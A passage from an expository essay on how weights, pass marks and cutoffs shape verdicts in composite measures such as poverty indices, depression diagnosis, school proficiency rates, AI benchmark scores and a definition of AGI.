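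One of the 18 missing rules is "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", which is a natural thing to want. For example, an evaluator may think that an AI system can break into a network if it can find a software flaw and exploit it, or if it can write a convincing email and forge a login page. Suppose some weights and a cutoff *k* expressed this rule. Both pairs that suffice would have to reach the cutoff:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ *k* and *w*₃ + *w*₄ ≥ *k*, so the four weights add up to at least 2*k*.

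But finding a flaw and writing an email are not enough together, and neither are exploiting a flaw and forging a page:

*w*₁ + *w*₃ < *k* and *w*₂ + *w*₄ < *k*, so the same four weights add up to less than 2*k*.

Both cannot be true, so no such weights exist.

Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, divides the missing rules into three types. Three rules have the form "this pair or that pair", one for each way to split four indicators into two pairs. Another three require at least one indicator from each of two pairs. Freixas and colleagues illustrate this type with a family whose weekend plans need the consent of at least one parent and at least one child. The other twelve are chains, such as "1 and 2, or 2 and 3, or 3 and 4". These 18 rules account for the difference between 168 and 150. The same proof works for all of them, because in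 each rule two pairs that suffice can exchange one member each and become two pairs that do not.

The general theorem behind this is that weights can express a rule if and only if no collection of winning combinations can exchange members so that all of them become losing. Freixas and colleagues trace the theorem to work on electronic circuits and, later, on voting.

The theorem applies to the diagnosis of major depression, which requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. If the other seven symptoms are A to G, a patient with low mood and A, B, C and D qualifies, and so does one with loss of interest and D, E, F and G. The same ten symptoms, counting D twice, can be divided between two patients who don't qualify. One has A to G but neither low mood nor loss of interest, and the other has only low mood, loss of interest and D. Whatever the weights, the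 two pairs of patients have the same total, so if both patients in the first pair reach the cutoff, at least one in the second must too. No weights and cutoff can therefore reproduce the rule. Psychiatrists instead apply two counts at once, at least five of the nine and at least one of the two. Canada has a similar rule for amending its constitution, which requires seven of the ten provinces with at least half of the population between them, and weights cannot express that either.

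As the list of indicators gets longer, weights can express a smaller share of the possible rules. With five indicators they can express 3,287 of 7,581 rules, or 43 per cent, and with six they can express 244,158 of 7,828,354, or 3 per cent. Evaluators who argue only about weights therefore exclude most of the possible rules, including any rule in which either of two separate pairs of abilities is dangerous but a pair with one ability from each is not.

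### Ties at the poverty cutoff

In the global MPI, each health or education indicator has a weight of 3/18, each living standards indicator has a weight of 1/18, and the cutoff is 6/18. There are 87 combinations of deprivations that make a household poor but would fall below the cutoff if any one deprivation were removed. All 87 add up to exactly 6/18, so a household with any of them has no margin above the cutoff.

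Small changes to the weights can break these ties. An analyst who thinks health is slightly less important than the other two groups might lower its weight from one third to 0.30 and raise education and living standards to 0.35 each. Each health indicator then weighs 0.15, each education indicator 0.175 and each living standards indicator 0.058, while the cutoff stays at one third.

| A household deprived only in | Combinations | Published score | New score | New verdict |
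|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both health indicators | 1 | 0.333 | 0.300 | not poor |
| One health and one education indicator | 4 | 0.333 | 0.325 | not poor |
| One health and three living standards indicators | 40 | 0.333 | 0.325 | not poor |
| Both education indicators | 1 | 0.333 | 0.350 | poor |
| One education and three living standards indicators | 40 | 0.333 | 0.350 | poor |
| All six living standards indicators | 1 | 0.333 | 0.350 | poor |

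A household whose only deprivations are a child's death and an undernourished member is no longer counted as poor. Neither are households with 44 other combinations of deprivations. No household is newly counted as poor, because the highest score below the old cutoff was 5/18, and the new weights raise no household below that cutoff above 0.292. The measured poverty rate can therefore fall but not rise, although the analyst meant to change the balance between the groups, not how strict the measure is.

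A smaller change would have flipped the verdict for the same households. Any unequal weighting of the three groups flips at least one combination, because at least one group then weighs less than a third, and a household with every deprivation in that group and none elsewhere falls below the cutoff. Rounding can also flip verdicts: truncating the weights to 0.166 and 0.055 and the cutoff to 0.333 would put all 87 combinations that exactly meet the cutoff below it.

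UNDP could remove the ties without changing any current verdict by lowering the cutoff to 0.295. Under the published weights, no score lies between 5/18 (0.278) and 6/18 (0.333), so this cutoff would class the same households as poor. The same holds under the analyst's new weights, because the 87 tied combinations all score at least 0.300 and every combination that fell short before still scores 0.292 or less. Much of the index's sensitivity to small changes in weights therefore comes from placing the cutoff at the upper end of a gap between possible scores, rather than from disagreement about who is poor. Larger changes would still matter, and the number of people affected depends on the survey data. Economists have tried 231 weightings on those data.

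### Stated weight and actual influence

People usually read a weight as a statement of importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, argue that this is a mistake, because an indicator's influence on a score also depends on how much it varies and how it is correlated with the other indicators. They measure influence with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*y* | *x*ᵢ]) / Var(*y*)

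Here *y* is the total score and *x*ᵢ is the value of indicator *i*. Suppose we group the cases by their value of *x*ᵢ and find the average total score in each group. *S*ᵢ is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of the total score. It is the share of the variance in total scores that would disappear, on average, if indicator *i* were the same for every case. When the relation between the indicator and the total is a straight line, *S*ᵢ is the square of their correlation.

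Paruolo and colleagues describe a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, weighted one third each. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78, and teaching and administration 0.016 each. The dean can correct this by rescaling all three to the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their influence after rescaling is 0.66 each, and that of publications is 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts for nearly three times as much as research even though the weights are equal.

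Indicators with unequal weights can also have nearly equal influences, as they did in 2009 in UNDP's Human Development Index, which rates countries by the average level of health, education and income.

| Indicator | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GDP per capita | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |

School enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but slightly more influence. Across the 142 countries, the correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so each indicator ranked the countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the correlations averaged only 0.24 and the weights mattered more. But the ratio of teachers to students still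 had half the weight of academics' opinions and only a quarter of the influence.

An index's designers cannot always give the indicators their stated importance by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do this for five indices, and for four of them some of the weights would have had to be negative.

For a count of indicators that are either met or not met, the formula becomes

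*S*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ² / Var(*c*)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cases that meet indicator *i*, *d*ᵢ is the difference in average score between the cases that meet it and those that do not, and *c* is the score. If the indicators are independent, *d*ᵢ is just the weight. An indicator that half of all cases meet then has about 13 times the influence of an equally weighted indicator that 2 per cent meet. One that every case meets, such as the criterion of pain receptors in the animal review by Birch and colleagues, has no influence at all.

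Yet dropping that criterion would have lowered six of the ten grades. The correlation ratio measures how much an indicator contributes to the differences between cases, and an indicator that adds the same amount to every score contributes nothing. But a verdict depends on how far a score is from a fixed cutoff, and that distance changes when every score falls by the same amount. Index designers can therefore use *S*ᵢ to find which indicators influence a ranking, but not which ones could change a verdict.

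### Why correlation makes weights matter less

The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that two differently weighted sums of the same positively correlated indicators become almost interchangeable as the number of indicators grows. Suppose that all the indicators have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation, *r*. One evaluator uses weights *w*ⱼ and another uses weights *v*ⱼ, and both sets sum to 1. The correlation between their two scores is

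ρ = [*r* + (1 − *r*) Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ] / √{[*r* + (1 − *r*) Σ *w*ⱼ²] [*r* + (1 − *r*) Σ *v*ⱼ²]}

The weights affect ρ only through the three sums. If there are many indicators and none has a very large weight, these sums are small. The terms in *r* then dominate both the numerator and the denominator, so ρ is close to 1.

Suppose two evaluators score AI models on twelve benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, which is a realistic figure. If one evaluator weights the benchmarks equally and the other gives six of them three times the weight of the other six, their scores have a correlation of 0.997. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would be 0.89. With benchmark correlations of 0.79, the evaluators' scores would have a correlation of 0.96 even if one used only six of the benchmarks and the other used only the remaining six.

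Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that equal weights predict outcomes nearly as well as weights fitted carefully to the data, and Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that simple equally weighted sums often predict better than expert judgement. Both results require that a higher value on each indicator be a sign of the same outcome. They are a good argument for equal weights when a designer has no strong reason to prefer one indicator to another.

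High correlations are a weaker argument for trusting a verdict. A high correlation means that two scores are close for most cases, but even a small difference can flip the verdict on a case near the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is the average score, the two evaluators with a correlation of 0.997 disagree about 2.3 per cent of systems, nearly all of them close to the cutoff. A system exactly on the cutoff under equal weights has an even chance of falling below it under the other weights. For a system 0.05 standard deviations above the cutoff, the chance is about one in four, and at 0.2 standard deviations it is one in 300. The evaluators who used separate halves of the list disagree about 9 per cent of systems.

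These calculations also assume that the model being assessed is typical of the population. The correlation between two benchmarks describes how scores have varied together across many models, but an individual model can still do very well on one and very badly on the other. For such a model, the choice of weights can matter a great deal.

### Do AI benchmarks measure one capability or many?

The figure of 0.79 is the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Its operator, Artificial Analysis, tests every model in the same way. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid work, and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with a score on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks had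 a positive rank correlation.

Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations. A standard test for the number of factors found only one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation the benchmarks shared. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the criteria Zhu had fixed in advance.

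Zhu got a slightly different answer by holding out each of the work benchmarks in turn and predicting models' scores on it from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors' advantage was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. The benchmarks therefore measure mostly one thing, perhaps with some further structure that a single index misses.

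The weights should therefore make little difference to how models rank on this leaderboard. The remaining variation matters more for whether a model passes a single benchmark. The typical error in predicting a work benchmark from the average of the others was 0.47 standard deviations, so a model can easily be on one side of a pass mark when its general level would put it on the other. If that indicator has a large weight, the model's overall verdict may change too.

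Part of the correlation also arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though with only 96 configurations the size of the fall is very uncertain. If the fall is real, weights matter more for comparing models released in the same month than for comparing models released over several years.

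The twelve benchmarks cover knowledge, coding, following instructions, long documents and work tasks, but they leave out a lot. Zhu excluded the only benchmark that used images because too few models had a score on it, and none of the twelve tests whether a model can remember something it learned last week. A broader list could include abilities on which models are much less consistent.

### Ten equal domains of general intelligence

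Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but people disagree about what would count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its measure takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on intelligence tests, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. Unlike a strict count, the measure gives partial credit within each ability. A system that scores 100 per cent in total is an AGI.

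OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. The table gives each model's score in each domain as a percentage of the maximum, followed by three sets of weights and the totals they produce.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Weight: equal domains | Weight: equal groups | Weight: reasoning and memory doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 10 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
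| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 10 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 10 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 10 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 10 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 10 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 10 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 10 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
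| Speed | 30 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 7.1 |
| **Total for GPT-4** | | | **27** | **26** | **24** |
| **Total for GPT-5** | | | **57** | **54** | **51** |

The column for equal groups uses nested weights, like those of the MPI. The definition's website lists four groups: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics most naturally fall under acquired knowledge, vision and hearing under perception, reasoning and the three kinds of memory under central executive, and speed under output. With these weights, GPT-5's total falls to 54 per cent. The scheme's weakness is that speed gets a quarter of the weight because it is the only ability in its group.

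The last column gives double weight to reasoning and memory, on the view that the other abilities depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck for current AI. This weighting gives GPT-5 a total of 51 per cent. Someone more interested in desk work could instead double the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which would raise the total to 66 per cent. With every weight kept between 5 and 15 per cent, a search found a lowest total of 43.5 per cent and a highest of 70.5.

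The size of these differences comes from how uneven GPT-5's domain scores are. Moving a share of the weight from one domain to another changes the total by that share times the difference between the two domain scores. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so moving 5 percentage points of weight from mathematics to memory storage lowers its total by 5 points. If a model scored between 90 and 100 in every domain, its total would stay in that range under any weights.

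Changing the weights doesn't change the verdict. An AGI must score 100 per cent, which requires full marks in every domain (an intersection rule), so GPT-5 fails under any weights that give more than zero to memory storage or any other domain in which it fell short. GPT-5 also never ranks below GPT-4, because it did at least as well in all ten domains. Only the overall score and claims based on it, such as that GPT-5 was more than 55 per cent of the way to AGI, depend on the weights.

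Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to give priority to breadth. This is reasonable for a definition of *general* intelligence, since a system should not be able to make up for missing abilities by excelling at a favoured few. Equal weights also make it harder to tune the formula to suit a particular model. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable and that their results depend on the choice.

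One objection to the equal weighting of the domains is that it depends on how the theory divides them. Memory gets 30 per cent of the weight because it is split into three domains, while reasoning is a single domain and gets 10 per cent. The weights within domains are also unequal. Speech recognition is worth 4 per cent of the total and planning 1 per cent, which would be hard to justify by their importance to intelligence.

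Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strengths offset severe gaps. The proposed alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

AGIₚ = [(1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵖ]^(1/*p*)

where *s*ᵢ is the score in domain *i* and *n* is the number of domains. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 drops from 58 per cent, the total that Fourati starts from, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

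Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. But Fourati's figures are also weak, because they depend heavily on the value used to replace zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With that floor, the domain scores in the table give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15 per cent. With a floor of one thousandth, it would be 31 per cent. Both floors are practically zero, yet the choice between them changes the result by more than any of the reweightings above. A stricter average doesn't change the verdict on AGI, since all these averages reach 100 per cent only when every domain does.

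The zero for memory storage partly reflects a decision about what to count. Users can work around the gap by giving a model very long documents to read or a database to search, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat these workarounds as masking a missing ability. If an evaluator gave half marks for them, GPT-5's total would rise by 5 points with the weights unchanged.

Published scores do not show how much the choice of weights matters for newer models. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but for none of the models released in 2026. Testing how sensitive a new model's total is to the weights would require its scores in all ten domains, not just the total.

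## Moving the lines: pass marks and the overall cutoff

Two evaluators who agree on the indicators and weights can still choose different pass marks or overall cutoffs. The hypothetical System A scored 72, 66, 58, 51, 44 and 20 per cent on its six tests, so it passed four with a pass mark of 50. If the evaluator raises the mark to 55, it passes only three, fewer than the required two thirds, and its verdict changes.

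When every test has the same pass mark and the same weight, a single result decides the verdict. System A needs four passes, so its verdict depends on its fourth-best result, 51. The system is above the cutoff when the pass mark is 51 or lower, and below it otherwise.

Another system might get 90, 88, 85, 84, 10 and 5 per cent. It also passes exactly four tests at a mark of 50, so its margin is zero, but its verdict doesn't change until the mark rises above 84. The margin alone therefore doesn't show whether a different pass mark would flip the verdict, which also depends on how close the individual results are to the mark.

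### Pass marks on everyday tasks

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how real results change when the pass mark moves. The benchmark has 77 tasks that people might give an AI assistant, such as comparing products or planning a trip. An AI judge rates each part of the finished work from 1 to 5, and the task's score is the weighted average of these ratings, as a percentage of the maximum. The work passes if it scores at least 85 per cent and no part gets a rating below 3.

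Huang and colleagues recalculated results at five pass marks for 19 systems, each a model combined with the software that runs it. The third column of the table applies a further rule to their figures, classing a system as capable if it passes at least half of the tasks.

| Pass mark | Attempts that pass | Systems that pass at least half the tasks | Rank correlation with the results at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
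| 75% | 53.86% | 11 of 19 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 7 of 19 | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 2 of 19 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 0 of 19 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0 of 19 | 0.87 |

The ranking of the systems hardly changes until the pass mark reaches 95 per cent, and either Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 is first or joint first at every mark. But the verdicts change a great deal. The number of systems judged able to do at least half of everyday tasks falls from eleven at a pass mark of 75 per cent to none at 90. At 85, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each pass 38 of the 77 tasks, one fewer than they need to reach half.

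Raising the pass mark or the overall cutoff can only remove cases, so the Jaccard overlap is the smaller share divided by the larger. It is 59 per cent (31.72/53.86) between pass marks of 75 and 85, and 23 per cent between pass marks of 85 and 95.

Systems with similar results can also switch order when the pass mark changes. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, run in the same software, pass the same number of tasks at a mark of 75. At 80, GPT-6 Sol passes six more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but at 85 it passes three fewer.

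The requirement that no part score below 3 makes much less difference. When Huang and colleagues dropped it, only five more of the 1,463 attempts passed, because work that scores 85 per cent overall rarely has a part below 3. Raising the minimum to 4 lowered the pass rate from 31.72 to 28.78 per cent.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The strictest pass mark requires every step of a task to be right. Under this rule, steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden leap on the whole task. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a task of *L* steps with probability *p*ᴸ. On a ten-step task, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time on each step succeeds 11 per cent of the time. Its success rate rises to 35 per cent at 90 per cent per step, and to 90 per cent at 99 per cent per step.

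In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that this explained many "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. Most of the reported cases came from scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When they rescored some of the same answers with partial credit, the improvement was gradual.

Later work showed that scoring only partly explains sudden improvements, and that some of them are real. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their training had reached a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

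All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits correct is useless, so a customer cares only whether the whole task succeeds. Using such a score to forecast is risky, however. A system that completes 11 per cent of ten-step tasks may seem far from useful, but halving its error rate on each step would raise that to 35 per cent. Koyejo later worked on EverydayBench, which has a strict pass mark but also reports average scores and results at other marks.

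### The overall cutoff moves in steps

With six equally weighted tests, the only possible scores are multiples of 1/6 from 0 to 1. Any overall cutoff *k* above one half and up to two thirds therefore requires four passes, so cutoffs of 0.55 and 0.65 give the same verdict on every system. But if one evaluator rounds two thirds to 0.66 and another to 0.67, the first requires four passes and the second five, because 4/6 is slightly less than 0.67. System A, which passes four tests, meets only the first evaluator's cutoff.

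With *n* equally weighted indicators, the cutoff *k* can produce only *n* different rules, however finely the evaluators specify it. Unequal weights can make the steps much smaller. Six tests with different weights can produce up to 64 different scores, and moving the cutoff within the gap between two neighbouring scores doesn't change any verdict.

Raising the cutoff *k* flips the verdicts on cases with scores at or above the old cutoff but below the new one, so the number of flips depends on how many cases lie in that range. Among the Indonesian adults whom Alkire and Foster studied, raising the cutoff from one deprivation to two flips the verdict on the 35.2 per cent who had exactly one deprivation, and raising it from two to three flips the verdict on the 18.6 per cent who had exactly two.

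A measure designed to pick out a rare condition can look stable across the whole population while many of its positive verdicts are fragile, because few cases lie near its cutoff but few lie above it either. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the cutoff starts at the average, the verdict changes for 4 per cent of all cases, which is 8 per cent of the half that were above it. If it starts two standard deviations above the average, the verdict changes for only 0.5 per cent of all cases, but only 2.3 per cent were above the cutoff to begin with, so 21 per cent of the positive verdicts are lost.

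### Asking experts where to draw the line

Examiners often ask a panel of experts to set a pass mark. In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimates the chance that the candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the score the judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of the judges' sums becomes the pass mark.

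Suppose three judges assess a 50-question test this way, and their sums are 34, 29 and 30, which gives a pass mark of 31. A candidate who scores 30 fails, although two of the three judges would have passed them.

In another method, judges who know the candidates' work sort them into competent and not yet competent, and the examiners set the pass mark where it best separates the two groups' scores. This can give a different pass mark, because the judges assess people rather than questions. In a 1989 review of comparisons between such methods, Richard Jaeger found that they usually produced different pass marks for the same test, and he recommended using several and weighing the results together.

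The Angoff method also depends on how well the judges can picture a borderline candidate. AI evaluators have had few chances to observe a model that is only just able to do something dangerous, whereas a teacher has met many pupils who only just understand fractions.

American states have set very different pass marks for the label "proficient". Achieve, an education organisation, compared the share of pupils rated proficient on each state's tests with the share on a national test (Education Week, 2016). In more than half the states, the state's figure for 2013–14 was 30 percentage points higher. States then raised their pass marks, which lowered their proficiency rates, and within a year or so 26 of them had narrowed the gap by at least 10 points in reading or mathematics. Some activists took the drop as evidence that the rates were meaningless, while Achieve welcomed the lower rates as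 more honest.

### Looking for a natural break

Nobody would need to choose a cutoff if people fell into naturally distinct groups. If major depression were a distinct condition that begins at five symptoms, people with five symptoms should differ sharply from people with four. Kendler and Gardner (1998), in *Boundaries of Major Depression*, looked for this difference in interviews with female twins from Virginia.

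They used two tests of whether a woman's symptoms indicated real illness. One was whether she had an episode of major depression in the following years, for which they interviewed 1,822 women three times each over about five years. The other was whether her twin sister had ever had major depression. If five symptoms marked a natural boundary, both risks should rise much more between four and five symptoms than between three and four or between five and six.

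Women with only three or four symptoms already had a significantly higher risk of a later episode than women without a depressive episode, and so did their sisters. Both risks generally rose with the number of symptoms, and a straight line described each relationship well. Adding a break at any point did not significantly improve the fit. The risk of later episodes seemed higher at seven or more symptoms, but this could have been chance, and the sisters' risk showed no such rise.

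Kendler and Gardner also tested the requirement that symptoms last two weeks and found that women whose episodes had lasted only 5 to 13 days were at higher risk too. They concluded that major depression may be "a diagnostic convention imposed on a continuum". The five-symptom requirement has not changed since.

The study was limited to white women, and Kendler and Gardner warn that mistakes in remembering symptoms could have blurred a real boundary. They add that a distinct illness might exist that these criteria detect poorly. But other studies support the finding that people below the cutoff are also unwell. *Setting Boundaries for Psychiatric Disorders*, a later article in the same journal, cites several that linked milder depressive symptoms to substantial disability.

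A cutoff can still be useful when it doesn't mark a natural break. Doctors have to decide whether to treat a patient, and a rule makes their decisions more consistent. But without a natural break, a patient with four symptoms is likely to be much like a patient with five, and something other than the symptoms has to justify treating only one of them.

### Choosing by the cost of each error

One possible reason is that the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a system has an ability with probability *p*. If the evaluator says "below" and the system does have the ability, the miss costs *C*ₘ. If the evaluator says "above" and the system does not have it, the false alarm costs *C*ₐ. The expected cost of saying "below" is *pC*ₘ, and the expected cost of saying "above" is (1 − *p*)*C*ₐ. "Above" is at least as good a choice when

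*p* ≥ *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ₘ)

To turn this into a cutoff, the evaluator needs to know how *p* depends on the number of tests passed. Suppose that, among earlier systems, the share that turned out to have the ability was 8 per cent for those that passed two of the six tests, 20 per cent for three, 45 for four, 75 for five and 95 for six.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability required for "above" | Cutoff | System A (four tests) |
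|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as much | 10% | three tests | above |
| 3 times as much | 25% | four tests | above |
| The same | 50% | five tests | below |
| One ninth as much | 90% | six tests | below |

If missing the ability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the better verdict changes between two and three passes. A system that passed three tests has a 20 per cent chance of having the ability. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.8 for saying "above" and 1.8 for saying "below", so "above" is better. For a system that passed two tests, the chance is 8 per cent and the expected losses are 0.92 and 0.72, so "below" is better.

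Evaluators can disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and still use the same cutoff. The cutoff moves in steps, so any ratio from 4 to 1 up to nearly 11.5 to 1 requires three tests. An evaluator who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm will therefore reach the same verdict on each system as one who thinks it is ten times as bad.

The probabilities are harder to get because the evaluator must estimate them from earlier systems whose abilities are known. They also depend on how common the ability is. If the odds, before testing, that a system has the ability fell to a quarter of their previous value, and the tests worked as before, the probability that a system with three passes has it would drop from 20 to 6 per cent, and with four passes from 45 to 17 per cent. If missing the ability is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff would then rise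 from three tests to four.

The two kinds of error may also hurt different people. The developer pays for unnecessary safeguards, while the public bears much of the harm from a danger the developer misses. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore set a higher cutoff than the public would want, even if both agreed on every probability.

### Trends and gaps in the percentage who pass

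The choice of cutoff also affects comparisons between groups and over time. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, American schools were judged by the percentage of their pupils who were proficient. Ho (2008) showed in *The problem with “proficiency”* that trends in this percentage, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps all depend on where the cutoff lies.

Suppose two groups of pupils take a test. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the average is 500 in the first group and 400 in the second. A year later, both averages have risen by 50 points, so the gap is still 100.

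| Cutoff | First group proficient | Second group proficient | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84% → 93% | 50% → 69% | 34 → 24 |
| 500 | 50% → 69% | 16% → 31% | 34 → 38 |
| 600 | 16% → 31% | 2% → 7% | 14 → 24 |

The gap narrows by 10 points with a cutoff of 400 but widens by 10 points with a cutoff of 600, so someone could use the same scores to claim either that the second group is catching up or that it is falling behind. Both groups improved by 50 points, but that improvement moves more pupils over the cutoff in whichever group has more pupils just below it. That is the second group at 400 and the first group at 600.

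A school's average score and its proficiency rate can move in opposite directions, and often do, according to the Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps*. If the weakest pupils improve a lot but stay below the pass mark, and a few pupils just above it slip below, the average rises and the rate falls.

Pass rates for AI systems have the same weakness. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both run in the same software, each pass 62 per cent of tasks when the pass mark is 75. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 13 percentage points at a mark of 85, by 16 at 90 and by 6 at 95. A reader who saw only the results at 75 would think the two systems equally good, although GPT-5.6 Sol produces excellent work far more often.

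The remedy is to compare whole distributions of scores, or at least averages. Both require the original measurements, which a count of passes discards.

### Objections to intermediate poverty cutoffs

Some economists object to any poverty cutoff that requires several deprivations. Datt (2017), in *Distribution-sensitive multidimensional poverty measures with an application to India*, argues that such a cutoff violates the basic principle that measured poverty should rise when a poorer person gives something to a richer one.

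In his example, three people are assessed on four indicators, and anyone with at least two deprivations is poor. Person 1 has two deprivations, person 2 has four and person 3 has none. Person 1 is at least as well off as person 2 on every indicator. On one indicator the line is 100, and person 1 has 70 while person 2 has 60. Person 2 then gives 40 to person 1, which leaves person 2 with 20 and person 1 with 110. Person 1 now has only one deprivation and is no longer poor.

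The number of poor people has fallen from two to one. An index like the MPI, which multiplies the share of poor people by their average score, falls from 0.50 to 0.33. By this measure the community is better off, although its poorest member has lost two thirds of what she had on that indicator to a richer neighbour. Datt adds that if many people are exactly at the cutoff, a series of such transfers could keep reducing measured poverty.

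Datt's solution starts with the union rule, which counts a person as poor if they have at least one deprivation, so person 1 remains poor after the transfer. An index that only counts deprivations still falls, from 0.50 to 0.42, because person 1 has one deprivation fewer and the count ignores how much worse person 2's shortfall has become. To satisfy the principle, the index must also give extra weight to deep shortfalls, for instance by squaring them. With squared shortfalls, the index in the example rises from 0.23 to 0.26 after the transfer. This weighting requires measuring the size of each shortfall, so the index can't use the many indicators that surveys record only as ordered categories.

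The poverty rate has the same problem under the union rule. If person 1 had been deprived only on the indicator that improved, the same transfer would have taken her out of poverty under that rule too. Any rate that counts people on one side of a line can fall in this way, so this is a stronger objection to counting people than to intermediate cutoffs.

Datt also argues that an intermediate cutoff ignores the deprivations of everyone below it, even severe ones. If a minimum in each area of life is a human right, one serious deprivation should be enough to count someone as poor. Alkire and Foster reply that they understand poverty as being deprived in several ways at once. Alkire and colleagues therefore deliberately leave out the deprivations of people who are not poor, much as a measure of income poverty ignores the incomes of people above the poverty line.

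Alkire and Foster also object that the union rule does little to identify the people who are worst off. Datt does not find this compelling, but there is some support for it. Alkire reports in *Multidimensional Poverty & its Discontents* that the union rule would have classed 58 per cent of people in 104 countries as poor, and the intersection rule almost nobody. The right choice depends on what the verdict is for. A court that enforces a right to schooling needs to know about every child without a school, whereas an agency with a limited budget needs a stricter rule.

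Pattanaik and Xu (2018), in *On Measuring Multidimensional Deprivation*, also see problems in how Alkire and colleagues identify the deprived and add up their deprivations. Under this method, a person's contribution to the index jumps at the cutoff. With six equally weighted indicators and a cutoff of four, a person with three deprivations contributes nothing. A fourth deprivation raises the contribution to 4/6, but a fifth adds only 1/6. A government that wanted to lower the index at the lowest cost would therefore help people with exactly four deprivations first and those with five or six last.

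Alkire and Foster (2019) have since addressed part of the criticism. *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement* proposes a family of measures, some of which respond to inequality among the poor. These measures could give the government in the example more reason to help the people with the most deprivations. They do not change who counts as poor, so they have no effect on individual verdicts.

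### Crowding at a known cutoff

A cutoff can also change the scores once people know where it is. Under No Child Left Behind, a school got credit for a pupil who moved from just below the line to just above it, but not for one who improved and was still far below it, so teachers had a reason to concentrate on pupils close to the line. In Colombia, local officials appear to have falsified the measurements.

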